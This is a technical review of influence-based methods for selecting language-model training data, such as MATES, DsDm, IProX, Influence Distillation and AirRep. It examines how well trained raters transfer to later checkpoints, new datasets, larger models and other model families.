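The difference between two models has a standard error of at most about 0.63 points (0.45 × √2). It is probably somewhat smaller, because both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones. With a standard error of 0.63 points, the gains are about 2.1 and 1.6 standard errors. The average gain across the two model sizes is about 1.2 points, with a standard error of 0.45, and the choice of questions alone would be unlikely to produce a gain that large.

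A bigger weakness in the evidence is that each method was run only once at each model size. A second run with different starting parameters and another random sample of pages would give a different average. In the BLISS experiments, two models trained on randomly selected data differed by 0.7 points. That is a single case, but it suggests that chance could account for much of a one-point gain.

MATES beat random selection on eight of the nine tests with the smaller model and on all nine with the larger one. But at each model size, the nine scores come from the same trained model, so a lucky training run could raise most of them together. MATES probably beats random selection, though the size of the gain is uncertain.

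The evidence that MATES beats other methods is weaker. SemDeDup gained 0.7 points at both sizes with slightly less compute than MATES and without measuring influence. MATES leads it by 0.6 and 0.4 points, differences that could be due to chance. The two methods address different problems, so a team could remove near-copies with SemDeDup first and then use a rater.

Yu and colleagues also report that the larger model needed only 43.3% of the total compute to match random selection, a figure as sensitive to small errors in the averages as the BLISS speedup. A simpler check is to compare selection with more training on random data. The compute used for selection would have allowed about 13% more of that training, which would have added perhaps 0.1 points of accuracy, judging by how slowly accuracy rose at the end of the BLISS runs. If the gain from selection is real, even half of it would justify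 the compute.

### DsDm and the choice of reference set

Engstrom and colleagues start from a linear datamodel, a formula that predicts a trained model's loss from the list of examples in its training set:

predicted loss = constant + the sum of θᵢ over the examples included

Here θᵢ is the fixed effect of example i, so the best k examples are those with the lowest θᵢ. As in MATES, the effects of different examples are assumed to add. Finding the θᵢ directly would mean training thousands of models on random subsets, so TRAK is used to estimate them. TRAK treats the network as linear in its parameters near their trained values, which turns training into a simple classification problem where influence functions work well. Its inputs are the gradients of the training examples, compressed by random projection.

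DsDm computes these gradients on four proxy models with 125 million parameters each, so it needs backward passes for every example, but only on small networks. In the comparison above, DsDm's selection took 4.37 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, almost twice as much as MATES used with the larger model. DsDm's scores don't depend on the model being trained, so a team can reuse them. After two 1-billion-parameter runs on the same data, the two methods would have used about the same total compute for selection.

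DsDm's own results look much better than its scores in the MATES comparison. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on data it selected averaged 38.3% on 15 tests, compared with 36.3% for random data. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on random data with twice the compute also averaged 38.3%. The selected pages often looked unpromising. For example, those chosen for a test of questions about Wikipedia passages included an advertisement for leather sofas that asked the reader a question. Selecting text that resembled high-quality sources did no better than random selection.

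The gains were concentrated in the skills that the reference set tested. Engstrom and colleagues combined LAMBADA with SQuAD, a reading test, and Jeopardy, a set of trivia questions. All of the net improvement came from the six tests of reading comprehension and world knowledge, while scores on the other nine fell slightly on average. When they used LAMBADA alone, accuracy on world knowledge dropped below that of random data. Yu and colleagues ran DsDm with LAMBADA alone, which puts it on equal terms with their own method, MATES, but probably understates what DsDm can do. These results also suggest that MATES might gain from a more varied reference set.

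The closest comparison of the scores themselves is the 200-step experiment with the smaller model, where the true labels did slightly better than the rater and DsDm did worst. Yu and colleagues found the same order with two examples in the prompt, at 46.3%, 46.1% and 45.6%. But both sets of results come from the same three models, so their agreement doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

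### IProX and the Influence Scorer

A team can also reduce the gradient computation. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents IProX, a three-step method that builds a proxy by compressing the target model.

1. Replace each large weight matrix W with the product of two thin matrices, A and B. The method chooses them to be most accurate where the layer's inputs are large and the loss is sensitive to its outputs, since those parts of W affect influence most.
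2. Train A and B so that the proxy's gradients point the same way as the target model's, while keeping its predictions close to the target's.
3. Compute every example's influence with the proxy, and fine-tune the target model on the top 5%.

Ordinary compression tries to reproduce W itself. Using it in the first step lowered the final average by more than two points.

The candidates came from Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 instructions with responses. Chen and colleagues compared IProX with smaller models from the same families and with an "Influence Scorer", their version of a trained rater. The table gives average scores on three tests, which cover general knowledge, reasoning and questions in several languages.

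| Source of the scores | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model's own gradients | 49.05 | 45.16 | 64.69 | 61.22 |
| IProX, 30% compression | 48.97 | 47.06 | 65.32 | 61.62 |
| Smaller model from the same family | 47.35 | 44.12 | 63.81 | 59.06 |
| Influence Scorer | 45.70 | 44.76 | 63.67 | 58.39 |

IProX beat the scorer on all four models. On Llama, about 70% of the difference came from the multilingual questions, for which the methods had only nine reference examples. Judging by the number of test questions, the gaps of 3.3 points on Llama and 2.3 on Gemma are too large to be explained by the choice of questions alone. The consistency across models also suggests that the advantage is real, although Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs.

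But this scorer is a weak example of a trained rater. Chen and colleagues froze one of the smaller models in the table and trained only an added output layer, using labels for 1% of Dolly, or about 150 examples. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder on 80,000 labels, and their rater was much less accurate when trained on only 1,000.

Chen and colleagues chose 1% because IProX also uses 1% of the data to build its proxy. This makes the comparison fair in the amount of data used, but not in time. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, computing gradients for all of Dolly took about 90 minutes on one GPU, while IProX took 43 to 51 minutes in total. In that time, a rater could have been trained on labels for about 5,000 examples, a third of Dolly, and still scored the rest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rater takes less compute, but they didn't test it with more labels.

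They attribute the scorer's results to its failure to preserve gradient information, and say it does notably worse than the smaller models on reasoning and multilingual questions. The second claim is true for Llama but not for Gemma, where the scorer did better than the 1-billion-parameter model on both tests and on the overall average. It also came within 0.4 points of the target model's own gradients, the source of its labels. Their main comparison has no random baseline, so it is unclear whether the scorer's choices helped any of the four models.

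In the Gemma results, IProX did 1.9 points better than the full model whose influence scores it approximates. A compressed copy may happen to find more useful data, as Chen and colleagues suggest, or the difference may be partly chance. Either way, matching the target model's gradient scores more closely doesn't guarantee a better training set. Researchers also disagree about which gradients to match. Kachler and colleagues left IProX out of their comparison because its scores, based on all the gradients, agreed poorly with their LoRA labels.

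### Influence Distillation

*Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2025) computes influence directly for a sample of examples and estimates it for the rest, as a rater does, but without training a separate network. The sample is 4,096 "landmarks" chosen at random from a pool of 200,000 instruction-tuning examples. The method has four steps.

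1. Compute the gradient of each landmark and its influence on the target task.
2. Give every example in the pool an embedding by measuring how the output of the target model's first few layers responds to small random changes in their parameters. This needs no backward pass.
3. Express each example's embedding as a weighted combination of the landmarks' embeddings.
4. Apply the same weights to the landmarks' influences.

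If an example's embedding is 0.6 times that of landmark A plus 0.4 times that of landmark B, and the landmarks' influences are 2 and 1, the example's estimated influence is 1.6. This works only if examples with similar embeddings also have similar gradients. Existing embeddings met this condition poorly, so Nikdan and colleagues designed their own.

The team then gives each example a training weight by solving

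minimise −Σ pᵢwᵢ + (λ/2) Σ wᵢ², with no negative weights and a fixed total

where pᵢ is the estimated influence and wᵢ the weight. With λ = 0, all the weight goes to the single best example, and a very large λ spreads it evenly. In between, the solution is wᵢ = (pᵢ − c)/λ for examples above some cut-off c, and zero for the rest. The team adjusts λ until exactly k examples have positive weights, then trains on them equally. For a single target this is just top-k. The variety comes from repeating the calculation for each target example and letting them choose in turn.

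Nikdan and colleagues ran each experiment three times, with a new pool each time, and kept 10,000 examples. The table gives the average gain over random selection across six tests. The RDS+ method compares the target model's internal activations.

| Target model | Influence Distillation | RDS+ | Training on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +2.30 | +1.85 | +2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.77 | +1.65 | +0.98 |
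| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +6.52 | +4.28 | +7.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.18 | −0.28 | 0.00 |

For Llama 2, the reported spreads across repeated runs imply a standard error of about 0.4 points for the gain over random selection, so that gain is well established. The 0.45-point lead over RDS+ is only about one standard error. For the smaller Qwen model, nearly all of the gain comes from SQuAD, where accuracy rose from 16.5% to 54.4% and varied by 13 points between runs.

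For Llama 2, Nikdan and colleagues estimate that selection takes 31% as much compute as RDS+, which needs one forward pass per example. This is about a tenth of the compute needed to calculate a gradient for every example. The estimate leaves out a short warm-up on 10,000 examples. Counted the same way, the warm-up would increase the compute for selection by nearly half, and RDS+ would then take about 2.2 times as much compute as selection instead of 3.2 times. With a larger pool, the warm-up would be a smaller share of the total.

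As with MATES, most of the remaining compute goes to processing the pool, which takes about four times as much compute as the landmarks. BERT-base would process the pool with about a sixteenth of the compute these embeddings need, so a BERT-base rater trained on the same 4,096 landmarks would need about a quarter of the total. Nikdan and colleagues did not compare their method with a trained rater, so its accuracy in this setting is unknown.

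They also did not test the method in pretraining, where they expect gradients to change too much for a single selection to be enough. Each selection point would then require new landmark gradients and embeddings. For the 16-layer, 1-billion-parameter model of Yu and colleagues, embedding one pool with its first four layers would take about 128 GPU-hours, compared with 154 for the training stage that follows. BERT needs less than 30 GPU-hours for the same pool, so it could be the better choice there even if it were somewhat less accurate.

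## Transfer to later checkpoints, new datasets and other models

A team that has made thousands of influence labels would like to keep using its rater when the model or the data change. Papers describe three different findings as generalisation, and they differ in how many new labels they require. In refitting, researchers repeat the whole recipe in a new setting with a full set of new labels and find that it works there too. In other experiments, they use a trained rater in the new setting unchanged, with no new labels. In a short refit, they adjust the trained rater with a smaller set of new labels.

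| What changed | Refitting | Unchanged use | Short refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | – | MATES, fixed raters | MATES, updated raters |
| Dataset | DataRater on the Pile and C4 | Influcoder on FineWeb; AirRep on Alpaca, Tulu and SafeRLHF | – |
| Size of target model | MATES and BLISS at 410 million and 1 billion parameters | AirRep up to 7 billion; BLISS at 2.8 billion | – |
| Model family | Influcoder on SmolLM2; BLISS on LLaMA; ALinFiK on Qwen, Llama and Gemma | AirRep on LLaMA | – |

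Most of the evidence comes from refitting the rater or using it unchanged. Most teams would probably want a short refit, but the table includes only one test of that, and it covers the smallest change, from one checkpoint to the next.

### Later checkpoints

Yu and colleagues compared their regularly updated rater with two fixed ones, each trained once on labels from a model that had been trained on random data for 10,000 or 50,000 steps. They probed new pages at successive checkpoints of pretraining and measured how well each rater predicted the new labels. The fixed raters stayed below a Spearman correlation of 0.5. The updated rater became more accurate as training went on, and its correlation reached about 0.7 at step 40,000.

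Age probably doesn't explain the whole gap. MATES also trains on random data for its first 10,000 steps, so the fixed rater from step 10,000 should be nearly the same as the first MATES rater. If "always" includes that checkpoint, this rater scored below 0.5 even when its labels were fresh, and the later raters must have improved for other reasons. By step 40,000, the updated rater had learned from 140,000 labels in total, and influence may also be easier to predict by then. Still, a rater with only 1,000 labels from step 40,000 reached about 0.55, higher than either fixed rater. Fresh labels clearly help, but the figures don't show how quickly an unchanged rater loses accuracy.

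Yu and colleagues found that models trained on examples chosen by the fixed raters had notably lower accuracy, especially early in pretraining, when the rater from step 50,000 is furthest from the model it chooses examples for.

A fixed rater can still beat random selection. Gu, Dong and colleagues achieved this by scoring their whole pool once, before training began. They averaged each label over five checkpoints of a proxy model, which may make a rater less dependent on the model's state at any one point in training.

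Individual pages can move a long way in the ranking. Yu and colleagues give four examples from a random sample of 80,000 pages.

| Page | Rank when highly placed | Rank at another checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Story about David and Jonathan | 1st at step 10,000 | about 6,400th at step 20,000 |
| Article on a Michigan football player | 2nd at step 20,000 | about 23,000th at step 30,000 |
| Slides on teaching critical thinking | 4th at step 30,000 | about 450th at step 40,000 |
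| Telescopic forklift training | 2nd at step 40,000 | about 6,000th at step 10,000 |

They suggest that the highest-ranked pages are first simple narrative, then factual articles, then academic text and finally rare specialist topics. Four pages are too few to establish this sequence. They also chose these pages to illustrate change, yet all four stayed in the top 29% at the other checkpoint, and three stayed in the top 10%. If rankings at different checkpoints were unrelated, all four pages would land in the top 29% less than 1% of the time. The pages at the very top change quickly, but a page's approximate rank seems to last longer. This would explain why an old rater is still somewhat useful for choosing the best fifth of a pool but is a poor guide to the best few pages.

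Updating the rater more often seems to bring little benefit. Yu and colleagues trained the 410-million-parameter model from step 40,000 to step 50,000 and updated the rater every 10,000, 5,000 or 2,500 steps. Average accuracy on the nine tests was 45.8%, 45.7% and 45.6%, and with two worked examples in the prompt it was 46.4%, 46.6% and 46.0%. The largest difference, 0.6 points, is about one standard error for a comparison between two models, so all the differences could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model's preferences may not change much within 5,000 steps, but the experiment covers only a late stage of training, and preferences could shift faster at the start.

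Frequent updates also require a lot of labelling. With the billion-parameter model, the 20,000 labels for one update take about 14 GPU-hours, or 9% of the time for a 10,000-step training stage. Four updates per stage would raise this to 36%.

As described earlier, continuing from the previous rater took less than half as many labels as starting again from BERT, which suggests that a short refit may be enough. But the target model, web dataset and reference set all stayed the same in that comparison. Far more could change with a new dataset or another model family, and continuing from the previous rater might then reduce the number of labels by less, or not at all.

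### New datasets

Influcoder, the encoder trained on gradient labels, is the clearest example of failure on new data. Kachler and colleagues trained a version of it on Dolly, a collection of instructions with responses, using SmolLM2-1.7B as the target model and reasoning questions as the queries. The encoder's ranking of other Dolly examples had a correlation of 0.60 with the ranking by gradient labels, but the correlation was only 0.06 on pages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text.

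If the FineWeb test used 800 examples, as the paper's other ranking tests did, the correlation of 0.06 is within two standard errors of zero. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, if the rater is used to choose a fifth of the examples, about half of those chosen would belong in that fifth at a correlation of 0.60. At 0.06, about 22% would, compared with 20% for a random choice.

Some of the fall in accuracy might have happened with any rater. Kachler and colleagues did not train an encoder on FineWeb, so it is unclear how accurate one would be. Most web pages may have similarly small effects on reasoning questions, which would leave little variation for an encoder to predict. Yu and colleagues show that a rater can learn to predict the influence of web text, but their reference set tests word prediction, which is closer to web text than reasoning questions are.

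Kachler and colleagues recommend gradient methods such as LESS and LoGra when the data may come from any source, because these methods measure each new text directly. The researchers have not tested whether a quick refit would restore the encoder's accuracy.

A smaller change in the data did much less harm. In the earlier toxicity test, the encoder had not trained on the collection that supplied the toxic examples, but it had trained on other toxic text and on similar ordinary conversations. Training improved its score in both versions of the pool. The encoder can therefore handle examples from a new source when it has seen the same kind of text before.

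AirRep, the encoder trained on the results of fine-tuning, held up better on new datasets. Sun and colleagues trained one version on FLAN and another on UltraChat, a large set of conversations, then predicted the results of fine-tuning on data that neither version had seen. Training raised the encoder's linear datamodeling score (LDS), multiplied by 100, by 20 points on held-out FLAN examples, 21 on Alpaca, 14 on Tulu and 19 on SafeRLHF. The gains on the last three average 18 points, close to the gain on FLAN, so most of what the encoder learned carried over.

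A second test supports the same conclusion for Tulu, which combines 12 source datasets. Sun and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked training example came from the same source as the query. Training the encoder raised the share of matches from 76.6% to 88.2%. The test measures similarity more than influence, but it shows that the encoder could distinguish types of data it had not been trained on.

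AirRep's labels all came from fine-tuning subsets of 1,000 examples, but it outperformed LoGra at the other subset sizes that Sun and colleagues tried, with a clearer advantage on the larger ones.

The exception was the safety test on SafeRLHF, where the top-ranked example had the same safety label as the query slightly less often after training. Sun and colleagues suggest this happened because UltraChat contains no harmful content, so training on it gave the encoder no incentive to preserve the distinction between safe and harmful text. This is plausible, but the drop was only 17 of 500 test examples, or about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent.

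### Why one encoder transferred and the other did not

No experiment has isolated the reason for the difference between AirRep and Influcoder, so the following explanations are all hypotheses.

The most likely explanation seems to be the distance between training and test data. UltraChat, Alpaca, Tulu and SafeRLHF all consist of prompts with responses, as does Dolly, but FineWeb pages have neither. Kachler and colleagues compute gradients on responses only, and work by Kim, Jung and colleagues suggests that an answer's format strongly affects the direction of its gradient. An encoder trained on Dolly could learn which answer formats help with reasoning questions, which would be of little use for ranking ordinary web pages. AirRep might also fail on web text, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

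AirRep also had many more labels, which came from 10,000 fine-tuning runs with 10,000 queries in each round of labelling. The main version of Influcoder learned from 3,000 pool examples and 1,500 queries. More variety should make it harder for an encoder to rely on the peculiarities of one dataset. But the number of runs can't be the whole explanation, because a version of AirRep trained on about 1% of the fine-tuning data matched a smaller version of LoGra. Its average LDS was about 14, compared with 8 for the untrained encoder, and three of the four datasets in that average were not in this version's training data.

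The kind of label may matter too. A gradient cosine describes one checkpoint and one set of added parameters, while the outcome of a fine-tuning run reflects dozens of training steps, and some peculiarities of the first gradient may not last through them. If so, retraining labels would teach an encoder more that generalizes. The two encoders also had different starting points, since AirRep began as a text-similarity model that had already learned to compare many kinds of text.

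Influcoder's score of 0.60 on familiar data can't be compared directly with AirRep's LDS of about 0.2, because Influcoder's test ranks single examples by their average influence, while the LDS ranks whole training subsets for each query. On new data, AirRep kept most of its gain, but Influcoder lost almost all of its accuracy.

Training both encoders on the same examples and testing them on the same web pages would distinguish between some of these explanations. If both failed, the difference between the datasets would be the likely cause. If only Influcoder failed, the kind of label would be a more likely cause.

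### Larger target models

A rater trained on a smaller model's influence transfers well to a larger model only if it has learned that influence well and the two models benefit from the same data. The second condition would limit even a perfect rater, because the same example can influence the two models differently.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether the training datasets that give a small language model a low loss also give a larger one a low loss. They used ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four built by selection methods. On each dataset, they trained models with between 40 million and 760 million parameters. They then compared the smaller models' losses with the largest model's on each of six test sets.

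Results from models with 57 million parameters correlated highly with those from the 760-million-parameter models. The smaller models took about 175 times less compute to train, because they had about 13 times fewer parameters and trained on about 13 times less text. With the 40-million-parameter models, which used 370 times less compute, the correlation stayed high on four test sets but was weaker on the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA.

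A small model can be informative about a task it does badly. On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, some small models did no better than guessing, yet their losses closely followed those of the large models. Accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the right answer first, while loss also reflects small changes in that answer's probability. This supports using loss in influence labels, particularly when the target model is still weak.

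These results, however, concern ten very different datasets, while a rater has to rank pages within one dataset. Two models could agree that Wikipedia is better than another source for answering trivia and still disagree about which Wikipedia pages help most. Khaddaj and colleagues also looked at individual test examples, and found that small and large models agreed on the great majority of those from HellaSwag but less well on those from SQuAD.

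Their selection experiment is closer to what a rater does. They used DsDm, the influence-based method described earlier, with proxy models of 125 million to 760 million parameters, and trained a 760-million-parameter model on the data each proxy selected. Every proxy gave much better results on SQuAD and LAMBADA than random selection. But the results began to decline when the proxy's training compute fell to a quarter of the large model's, which corresponds to about half its parameters. Agreement about single examples therefore seems to weaken sooner than agreement about whole datasets.

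In a similar test with image classifiers, Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to estimate the influence of training images, then used the estimates to predict the largest model's losses. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the estimates came from models up to 1,000 times smaller. Even 0.21 is a low score, so estimates from models of any size left much of the largest model's behaviour unpredicted.

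Sun and colleagues directly tested whether a trained rater, AirRep, transfers to larger models. They made all its labels with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 500-million-parameter model, and used the encoder unchanged for target models from the same family with up to 7 billion parameters. On FLAN, AirRep's LDS was comparable to that of the best gradient methods at every size, although those methods took far more compute. However, one version of the encoder had trained on FLAN, so this result doesn't show whether the encoder would also work for a larger model and unfamiliar data at once.

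Models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all did better when fine-tuned on the examples that AirRep selected for each FLAN task than on randomly selected ones. The gradient methods, which took their gradients from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, also beat random selection at all three sizes. Since the small model's gradients transferred too, AirRep's success probably owes as much to the agreement between models as to anything special about its encoder.

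Models of different sizes don't always agree on which training examples are influential. In their work on IProX, Chen and colleagues warn that little is known about how the learning dynamics of an ordinary smaller model relate to those of the target. In their experiments, data chosen with such a model gave average scores 0.9 to 2.2 points lower than data chosen with the target's own gradients. The difference can be larger for single queries. When Grosse, Bae and colleagues traced the shutdown dialogue, a small and a large model had quite different top results.

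Hao and colleagues ran the largest pretraining test of reusing a rater without changes. They used a score model and a proxy, each with 160 million parameters, to select data for a 1-billion-parameter model, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the same data. They did not train the score model on any information from the larger model. They apparently also reused the MATES selection from the smaller experiment. The table shows average accuracy after each round of 10,000 steps.

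| Method | Round 1 (random data) | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATES | 45.9% | 47.4% | 47.6% |
| BLISS | 45.2% | 47.6% | 49.0% |

The result suggests that BLISS's choices suit a larger model at least as well as MATES's do. It doesn't establish how useful either set was, because no model trained on random data in all three rounds. Further training on any data would have produced much of the improvement after the first round. BLISS's lead of 1.4 points in round 3 is about 2.2 standard errors, counting only the variation from the choice of test questions, but each method had only one run.

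The two models were at the same training step whenever they received new data. If influence depends on the stage of training, this should have helped the transfer, and data selected for the end of a small run might suit the start of a larger one less well.

By contrast, the MATES results at 410 million and 1 billion parameters support refitting the rater for each model. Yu and colleagues used each model to make new labels and trained a separate rater for it, so these results do not show whether the smaller model's rater would have worked for the larger one.

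### Other model families

Most of the results for other model families also involve refitting. When Kachler and colleagues changed the target from Qwen3-4B to SmolLM2-1.7B, they computed new gradient labels with the new target and trained a new encoder. The correlation of 0.60 on Dolly shows that their recipe also works outside the Qwen family, but they did not apply an encoder trained for one family to the other. Pan, Lin and colleagues likewise trained a separate ALinFiK rater for each of their four target models.

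Hao and colleagues tested BLISS on a LLaMA model with 500 million parameters, using a 134-million-parameter LLaMA as both proxy and score model. They had to change the training procedure. They began each round by training the proxy to match the target's predictions more closely, and they reset it periodically during the round as well as at the start. After three rounds, average accuracy was 45.7% with BLISS and 45.0% with MATES, up from 43.1% after the first round on random data. With only one run each, this small difference is weak evidence that BLISS is better, but the result suggests that the method can work with another architecture.

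Sun and colleagues tested the AirRep encoder on a different model family without retraining it. The encoder had been trained on labels from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and they compared its predictions with the results of fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA. It achieved a higher LDS than LoGra, even when LoGra used LLaMA's own gradients. AirRep has an advantage in this test because its training objective closely resembles the LDS, but an encoder that had mostly learned the peculiarities of Qwen should still have done badly. Sun and colleagues describe the result as generalisation across similar language models, and these two are fairly similar, since both are small and predict the next word.

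A rater transferred from Qwen to LLaMA, but MATES needs new labels for the same model 10,000 steps later. This may be because fine-tuning starts from finished models, and two finished models trained on large amounts of web text may have learned much the same things. A model early in pretraining is still learning basic facts and patterns, so the most useful pages can change quickly. The two experiments also use different labels and measures, so comparing them directly is risky.

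An encoder used unchanged gives the same scores for LLaMA as for Qwen, so it can capture only the influence that the two models share. That may be enough for choosing data that help both, but the scores cannot explain why LLaMA might give a harmful answer where Qwen does not.

The benefit of reusing a rater unchanged depends on how much compute refitting it would take. Making AirRep's full set of labels took about 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training the encoder took about 5 more, or roughly 200 GPU-hours in total, so reusing it saves substantial compute for each new target model. Influcoder's setup for the factual test took under eight minutes, so a team could repeat it for every new model or dataset.

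### Checking a rater in a new setting

A team can find out whether its own rater still works by labelling a few hundred new examples.

1. Draw 300 examples at random from the new pool.
2. Label them with the current target model. Use the same reference set and the same procedure as for the rater's original labels, since a change in either would alter what the test measures.
3. Score the same examples with the old rater and compute the Spearman correlation between its scores and the labels.
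4. Repeat the calculation with a simple alternative, such as the length of each text or its similarity to the reference set. If the alternative does as well, the rater adds nothing.

Computing 300 labels with one-step probes on a billion-parameter model takes about 12 minutes on one GPU. The next table shows the approximate 95% range for the true correlation, given the value measured on 300 examples.

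| Measured correlation | Likely range |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.58 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.75 |

This is precise enough to detect a collapse like Influcoder's on FineWeb or to distinguish an outdated MATES rater from a current one, but not to choose between raters with correlations of 0.65 and 0.70.

AirRep needs a different check because its labels describe subsets of the training data. Sun and colleagues used 100 random subsets for each test dataset. At the speed of their original labelling, fine-tuning a 0.5-billion-parameter model once on each of 100 subsets would take about 1.6 hours on one A100, and larger target models would take longer.

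The check needs no extra labels during pretraining. Yu and colleagues already make 20,000 new labels at each update, so a team following their method can score the labeled pages with the old rater before training it on the new labels. Repeating this at every update would show how quickly the rater goes out of date in that run and whether the team could update it less often.

If the correlation is too low, the team can label another 1,000 examples and briefly train two raters on them, one starting from the old rater and the other from the original pretrained encoder, then compare both on the 300 test examples. If the rater that started from the old one is clearly more accurate, the old rater is still a useful starting point and the team can continue from it. If the two are about equal, the team should start from the pretrained encoder and make a full set of new labels.
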